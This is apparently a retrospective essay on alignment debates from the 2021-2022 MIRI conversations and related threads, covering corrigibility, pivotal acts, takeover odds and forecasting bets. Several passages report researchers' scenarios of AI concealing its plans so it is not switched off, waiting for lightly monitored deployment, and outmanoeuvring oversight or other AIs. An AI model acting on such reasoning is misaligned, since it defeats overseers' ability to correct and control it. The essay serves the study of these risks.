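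Byrnes's idea depends on whether an AI's preferences are only about the final outcome or also about what happens along the way. An AI that wants humans to end up in control could take power from them and give it back later, but one that wants humans to *remain* in control could not. Byrnes suggested combining a preference of this second kind with the AI's ordinary goals, perhaps through a weighted average with a minimum acceptable level of human control. He called the exact form an open question.

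A commenter called awenonian objected that the proposal assumes the hardest part is already solved. Much of the debate had been about how to point a powerful system at anything at all. If developers could point one at an abstract idea like "the humans remain in control", awenonian asked, why wouldn't they point it at what humanity would want on reflection? awenonian added that an AI that wanted humans in control but wasn't otherwise corrigible might seize the future and force people to stay in charge. Byrnes replied that he would choose the better goal if anyone knew what it was, but since nobody did, knowing how to build a corrigible AI would be useful. This is a good reason to want corrigibility, but awenonian was right that it doesn't solve the problem of pointing a system at a chosen goal.

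The participants didn't share a definition of corrigibility. For Ben Pace, a corrigible paperclip maximiser makes paperclips but doesn't resist when somebody goes to turn it off. Algon listed several other definitions. In one, the AI defers to people because it is unsure what it should want. In another, it is indifferent to having its goals changed because its designers compensate it for the loss, though it might still kill them for spare parts. Algon also described Christiano's version, in which the AI knows it should defer to people and preserves that deference in itself and in any AI it creates. A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another, so the claim that corrigibility is possible means different things depending on the definition.

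Another reader proposed settling for a "semi-aligned" AGI, which would bring about a dystopia but not extinction. The answer, probably Yudkowsky's, was "Nope," because such an AGI would be at least as hard to align as one built for a limited pivotal task. Accepting a terrible outcome wouldn't make the problem easier. A commenter named Yitz found this odd, since a static dystopia seemed a much larger target than kindness in all its complexity. But the comparison in the reply was with a limited task, not kindness. To keep people alive indefinitely, even in a dystopia, an AI would still have to understand what counts as a living person and continue to care about it.

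### Whether human kindness is a precedent

Karl von Wendt asked Yudkowsky whether he would destroy the world if he were superintelligent. If not, von Wendt reasoned, something in human thinking must prevent it, and perhaps developers could give an AGI the same thing.

Yudkowsky answered that from the standpoint of natural selection he *would* destroy the world, because he would transform it without filling it with copies of his DNA. He would give other people "nice stuff", because that is the unpredictable desire he happened to end up with. For millions of generations, evolution selected his ancestors strictly for spreading their genes, but he doesn't care about that at all. AI developers are in evolution's position, so they should expect an equally unpredictable result.

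Von Wendt drew the opposite lesson, that if Yudkowsky has a goal that spares other people, then such a goal exists and a neural network can hold it. ESRogs replied that nearly everyone already wants to put human values into AGI and that the difficulty is in the details. TurnTrout called how people form their values one of the most important and neglected questions in alignment. AprilSR guessed that emulating a human brain and making it superintelligent might work if nobody built an AGI first.

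Human kindness is the sort of single worked example Soares had asked optimists for, and it shows that general intelligence and concern for others can go together. But no human has had a superintelligence's power, so nobody knows whether the concern would last. Kindness also arose from a process that was selecting for something else, so it is weak evidence that developers can produce it on purpose.

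### When a method stops working

An anonymous reader asked what happens when an alignment method works on weaker systems but fails on more capable ones. Christiano thought that such methods typically work until the AI can outsmart or overpower the oversight process, after which training mostly stops constraining its behaviour. He was sceptical of near misses in which the AI has learned part of what people value, and thought the most likely result was a universe with little connection to anything people directly care about.

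Christiano thought this might not be a total loss. He gave a less than 50% chance that the outcome would be morally acceptable. One possible reason was that people might have been in the AI's position and shouldn't worry too much about who gets to shape the universe. He also gave a roughly 50% chance that the AI would leave humans a tiny slice of the universe, such as one part in 10³⁰, either because it cared enough or because it traded with kinder civilisations. But conflict between aggressive civilisations could be horrifying for people.

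A second answer, very probably Shah's, basically agreed with Christiano and put numbers on the reader's categories.

| How much of the intended goal carries over | Probability | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | The reader's example was galaxies full of paperclips. |
| Some | 5% | The reader's example was galaxies full of simple, vaguely human happiness. Shah had no story that led here and included it to allow for errors in his model. |
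| A lot, but something still goes wrong | 30% | Shah included worlds in which people become digital and enhance their minds, but an AI controls space and leaves them only Earth. |

Shah had barely thought about the question and expected more information to change his figures a lot. The figures apply only to cases in which alignment has failed, so the 65% isn't an estimate of P(doom). The 30% isn't a chance of safety either, because confinement to Earth would permanently cut off most of humanity's prospects, and many people would count that as an existential catastrophe even if everyone alive did well.

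### Whether anyone would notice in time

Christiano's account is hard to test, because it implies that a failing method will look fine until the AI can beat its overseers. An AI might also understand what people want without being constrained by it. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a commenter called mlogan gave the example of an AGI told to make steel, which may understand human wishes just as it understands metallurgy but have no interest in fulfilling them. It would also know that people would switch it off if they saw its plans, so it would have a reason to hide them.

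Shah also estimated a 95% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, would come after deployment, meaning the use of a system mainly for its outputs rather than to see how it behaves. He expected a system to be monitored less after deployment and to receive more than 99% of its inputs then, so an AI waiting for the right opportunity would probably find it in that period. Shah hadn't thought very hard about the figure and said he should probably lower it a bit. But if his reasons are sound, good behaviour before deployment is weak evidence that an alignment method will keep working afterwards.

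Signer asked whether organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI, before turning GPT-3 on, had estimated the chance that it would kill everyone. Signer also asked whether anyone had pretended to be a misaligned model to see if such a model could manipulate the researchers. Shah very strongly predicted that they had done nothing like this, because they would have been confident that GPT-3 wasn't capable enough to be a threat. He planned to do such checks in future and assumed that the safety teams planned to as well, but he was less sure what people outside those teams thought.

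On Christiano's account, checks of this kind are useful only while the AI can't yet fool the people who run them.

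## Pivotal acts, institutions and the pace of progress, 2022 to 2026

If overseers can't tell in time that an alignment method has failed, a lot depends on who builds the first powerful systems and what they do with them. Yudkowsky's answer is the pivotal act. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Raemon asked whether such an act was really the goal, or mainly shorthand for the level of intelligence at which an AI has to be truly safe.

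The commenter who replied on Yudkowsky's behalf said he meant it literally. The standard example in the thread was melting all the GPUs, the chips that AI developers use for training. The most plausible acts Yudkowsky knew of required an AI roughly capable of inventing nanotechnology. If a much weaker AI were enough, he would want everyone to switch to that safer level of capability. If people could end the danger before AGI, they could leave most other questions for later.

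Donald Hobson imagined such a weaker system, an AI that only approximates quantum mechanics, with software that lets engineers drag atoms into place and optimise a tiny motor. It would know very little about people and so would struggle to manipulate them. VojtaKovarik answered that the hard part is building such machines, not designing them. He also didn't see why human intelligence plus narrow AI couldn't achieve a pivotal act, and suggested that more people try to work out a plan. Bensinger liked that suggestion, though he was confident that Yudkowsky considers AGI necessary for nanotechnology at realistic levels of investment. Gram Stone asked how nanotechnology would save anyone, given that it would also produce much better computer hardware.

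### Shah's alternative

Shah also wanted to bring existential risk down to nearly zero, but by a different route. Researchers would find a way of aligning AI that takes few resources compared with making it more capable. Everyone would use it, and regulation would deal with any holdouts who could still build dangerous systems.

The plan depends on the method placing almost no burden on developers. Most would then adopt it willingly, and regulators would need to deal with only a few, instead of restraining a whole industry in which every developer had a reason to skip safety. Shah expected Yudkowsky to agree that this plan would count as a pivotal act, but to object that it relied on "magical low-cost alignment" that nobody would find in time. Shah therefore saw the crux as whether such a method can exist, and perhaps also whether people would be sensible enough to use it.

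Shah found that people who had taken their views from Yudkowsky often pictured a pivotal act as a single dramatic event, saw none in Shah's plan, and concluded that the plan would end in extinction. Shah thought they misunderstood the term, because a plan that ends the period of danger has succeeded even if nothing dramatic happens.

Yudkowsky had once hoped to reduce competition between AI projects by giving them a visibly fair goal. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that an AGI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. When Raemon asked whether discouraging races had been one of his aims, Yudkowsky said yes, but he no longer saw much evidence that AGI projects could understand the problem the proposal was supposed to solve. The proposal can't stop a race between several projects if at most one of them understands that problem.

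### Many aligned AIs against one misaligned AI

Steven Byrnes suggested that another crux was whether a single misaligned AI, built accidentally by a secret military laboratory, could defeat all the helpful AIs that almost everyone else had built. He understood Yudkowsky to think it could, because nothing could defend against self-replicating nanomachines. Byrnes himself thought it could go either way. Shah called the question "moderately cruxy", but less important to him than the difficulty of aligning very capable systems.

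An anonymous commenter offered some evidence from the board game Hex. Researchers had trained agents of different sizes to play it and found that an agent needs about twice its opponent's computing power to win two-thirds of the time. A simple contest gives the same result if each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. A player with *a* units beats a player with *b* units with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 2/3 when *a* is twice *b*.

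On this model, aligned AIs with 99% of the computing power would beat a rogue with 1% in 99 conflicts out of 100. But a single defeat could be fatal, and the chance of at least one defeat in 69 independent conflicts is 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. Shah's plan would still need regulators to keep the number of stragglers small. Hex also gives both players the same kind of moves, so it can't show whether real attackers have better moves than real defenders.

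Bensinger thought they do. In his view, physics doesn't allow shields that can withstand the strongest weapons, and extra intelligence mostly gives more time to strike first. The commenter replied that nuclear powers coexist without shields because none can be sure of destroying all of another's weapons, and that an AI with a vast number of copies could threaten retaliation just as credibly. Bensinger answered that human governments care about their citizens and cities, whereas an AI might care about nothing on Earth and could send backups of itself into space. He added that an AI that expects to win the universe has little to lose in a war over one planet.

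The commenter dropped the argument from mutual destruction but argued that uncertainty about the winner would still favour peace. In one example, an AI that goes to war has a 30% chance of losing 99% of what it values and otherwise loses nothing, while peace guarantees it 60%. The commenter concluded that the AI would choose peace, but war has the higher expected value, at 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 1%, or 70.3%. Peace is better only if the chance of losing the war is above about 40%, so this kind of deterrence needs closely matched sides. Bensinger didn't expect that much uncertainty and thought the stronger side would attack.

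Both were describing AIs that already have extreme technology. The commenter thought the main danger came earlier, from one misaligned AI getting far ahead of everyone else, and so gave priority to detecting such projects.

### Would laboratories and governments behave sensibly?

In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Raemon asked questions about whether civilisation generally behaves sensibly. The first was whether major AI organisations would realise that AI could end the world and have any process at all for handling the risk. Shah answered "Clearly yes?" and pointed to their safety teams. He was more than 95% confident that this held even for the larger technology companies, and thought it was probably true of Chinese organisations if they became major AGI developers.

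He expected government regulation to reduce existential risk on balance, because companies trade speed against safety and even random regulations are unlikely to make them faster. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rule that forces companies to share their research. If he also counted militaries racing to build AGI, he expected the net effect to be harmful, but he called that view really unstable.

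He had mixed feelings about civilisation as a whole. He complained of crazy incentives, minorities with vetoes and officials who knowingly take bad decisions that look good, yet he thought most people acted reasonably within their constraints. To change his mind, a theory would have to predict not only the response to COVID but also society's less famous responses, such as seatbelt rules, property taxes and the light regulation of knives.

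Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about governments. According to MIRI's index, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he predicted in September 2021 that governments wouldn't prepare for AI's effects, coordinate around them or otherwise engage competently.

Shah's prediction about companies came true, but it was an easy one. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Raemon later asked the harder question of whether such processes would be sufficient, which Shah's reply doesn't address. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can weaken them, so having one is weak evidence of what a company will do when safety requires major sacrifices.

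Governments have taken some action. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law seems likely to speed up AI development, which fits Shah's modest prediction. But his plan needs much more from regulators, who would have to find and stop a developer that is hiding. Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as competent.

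One commenter quoted a hopeful plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis thought that when AI approached a "gray zone", the best course might be to pause improvements and analyse the systems in minute detail. He wanted the world's best scientists to help and had told the mathematician Terence Tao that this work was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The plan assumes that developers will recognise the gray zone, and that the leading developer will be able to stop while its competitors continue.

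### The Olympiad predictions

How much time institutions have depends partly on takeoff. Christiano and Yudkowsky found it very hard to agree on a bet about it because each thought his own view fitted the present world well. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for top secondary-school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the terms in February, shortly before the question session.

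| Prediction for the contests of 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold | 8% | 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| An AI built before the contest can solve the hardest problem | 4% | No figure | No |

Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano treated that as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was also about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which would have allowed a few more months. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter condition that somebody had built the AI before the contest.

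In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Some commenters weren't sure at first that this met the terms, but the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither system solved problem 6. The previous year a DeepMind system had solved that year's problem 6, which nearly all the human contestants failed to solve. But Christiano's definition made problem 3 the hardest in that contest, so his 4% prediction held partly because of how he had worded it.

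Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, so he earned log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, then withdrew this as a general recommendation because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. One commenter would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%.

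Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. It might raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The first change multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the second doubles them. He expected somewhat smaller changes if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

He gave several reasons why the result would reveal little about takeoff. Nobody had a trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, and such work had little economic value. His theory predicts smooth progress mainly in crowded, valuable fields. Another commenter in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. If so, the medal is evidence for their judgment at least as much as for Yudkowsky's theory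 of intelligence.

An AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and two companies reached gold the next year. This is better evidence that progress was fast than that it was sudden. It looks more like a crowded field moving quickly than one group making a discovery that leaves everyone else behind. Christiano had forecast slower progress, but the steps fit his picture reasonably well.

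### Riemann, growth and Shah's date

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had also discussed a harder mathematical test, a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky suggested that such a proof, if it came before AI greatly accelerated the economy, would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave about a 1/3 chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky guessed that the chance of a proof before the end of the world was about 65% if AGI was fairly distant and 40% if it was about five years away. He warned that existing methods might be enough to prove the hypothesis while AGI still needed large new ideas.

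The proof came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it while working with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. World economic growth was still far below 7% a year.

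This favours Yudkowsky only slightly. Christiano had thought the outcome fairly likely, and soon added that it wouldn't surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth to come quite late. They also never agreed how much human help an "automated" proof could involve. Christiano said a stronger sign of sudden takeoff would be a clever idea from a small team that helped more than using several times as much computing power. He expected such leaps to become rarer as a field grew.

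Yudkowsky named events that would look more like Christiano's world: fairly good programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, or the world economy doubling in four years before the end of the world. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case the money would be of little use. Christiano didn't expect the salaries, and thought people would have to face the alignment problem before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model.

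In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a reader asked in which year the chance of AGI reached 10%, and what the chance of doom was if AGI arrived that year. Shah replied "2030, 20%". Elsewhere he gave "maybe 2030" as his 10% date for systems that pose an existential risk. The Riemann hypothesis was proved more than three years before 2030, so 10% now looks low, although mathematics is only one part of what an AGI would have to do.

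Matthew Barnett asked how various discoveries would affect researchers' plans. Shah said that he often acted on his 10% date rather than his median. If all his dates moved closer, he would care more about influencing the organisations that build AGI, but he was already well placed for that at DeepMind, so his work wouldn't necessarily change. If they moved further away, he might work on stranger alignment theory, perhaps at ARC. Halving the peak rate of economic growth during takeoff wouldn't affect his plans, because he expected everything important to happen before that peak.

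### Who could contribute

Yudkowsky was still offering suggestions a few months before he refused to advise the new doctoral student. In early September 2021, according to MIRI's index, he suggested preparing to run large, secret alignment experiments, encouraging secrecy in general, and finding more exceptional researchers. By March 2022 it wasn't clear to him "what makes a difference at this point". Another reader asked for advice that would work in the 10% of worlds that might not be doomed, and got no visible answer from him.

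Readers then proposed hiring Terence Tao. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said MIRI would certainly pay him if he wanted to work on the problem, but advisers always said money couldn't interest people of his ability in a problem they didn't already care about. Some readers thought this was worth testing on Tao.

Matt Putz asked what fraction of people could do useful alignment work with training, funding and good mentorship. Christiano thought alignment would eventually resemble other fields, in which a few people contribute enormously but many others are useful too. But he said experienced researchers currently had little time for mentoring and no clear idea of what everyone should be doing. He guessed the short-term standard would be about as high as for a tenure-track job at a top university. He thought people who could work independently might also do something valuable, but that this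 was harder.

Shah set a lower bar for funding. He thought that with good mentorship, most people who could get into any machine-learning doctoral programme would deserve it, as would a similar number of others, such as strong programmers. Mentors already had ideas that ordinary, steady research could advance, but they spent their time with the strongest candidates, so many capable people had no mentor. He hoped that within a few years newcomers could learn enough from written material to work alone.

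These answers follow from the researchers' views of the problem. More people will help if existing ideas are promising, but if those ideas are all hopeless, the field needs somebody to invent a better one. Bensinger described MIRI's hiring in nearly those terms. MIRI most needed people with promising new ideas, who seemed to be rare, and then executives who could run large projects. It would consider it crazy not to fund anyone whose approach had "a shred of hope". He sent engineers to Redwood Research, another alignment group, which needed them more.

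### What the participants did next

A month after the thread, in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He posted it for April Fools' Day, but few readers took it as only a joke. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so doubling tiny odds is as worthwhile as doubling larger ones. With this measure, he gave newcomers something to aim for without promising that it would work.

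In June he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, in which he restated his case for a pivotal act. Christiano replied that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calling an AI-enabled pivotal act a misguided idea. Christiano argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually by improving alignment research, demonstrating the risks and taking up opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow, so no single act would have to be decisive. This is close to Shah's position in the thread, and it depends on the same assumption that useful AIs can be aligned early enough.

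In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had earlier predicted that governments wouldn't engage competently, but he can consistently think that such a demanding agreement is unlikely and that nothing else would work.

Christiano didn't become much more optimistic. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The larger figure includes disasters that don't involve a takeover. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Ngo left OpenAI the same year and said that events there had made it harder for him to trust that his work would benefit the world.

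Shah stayed at DeepMind and led the writing of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and assumes that AI will progress without large, sudden jumps. Its first defence against misalignment is better oversight during training, including using AI to help people judge other AIs. It also proposes monitoring and restricting AI systems in case training leaves them misaligned.
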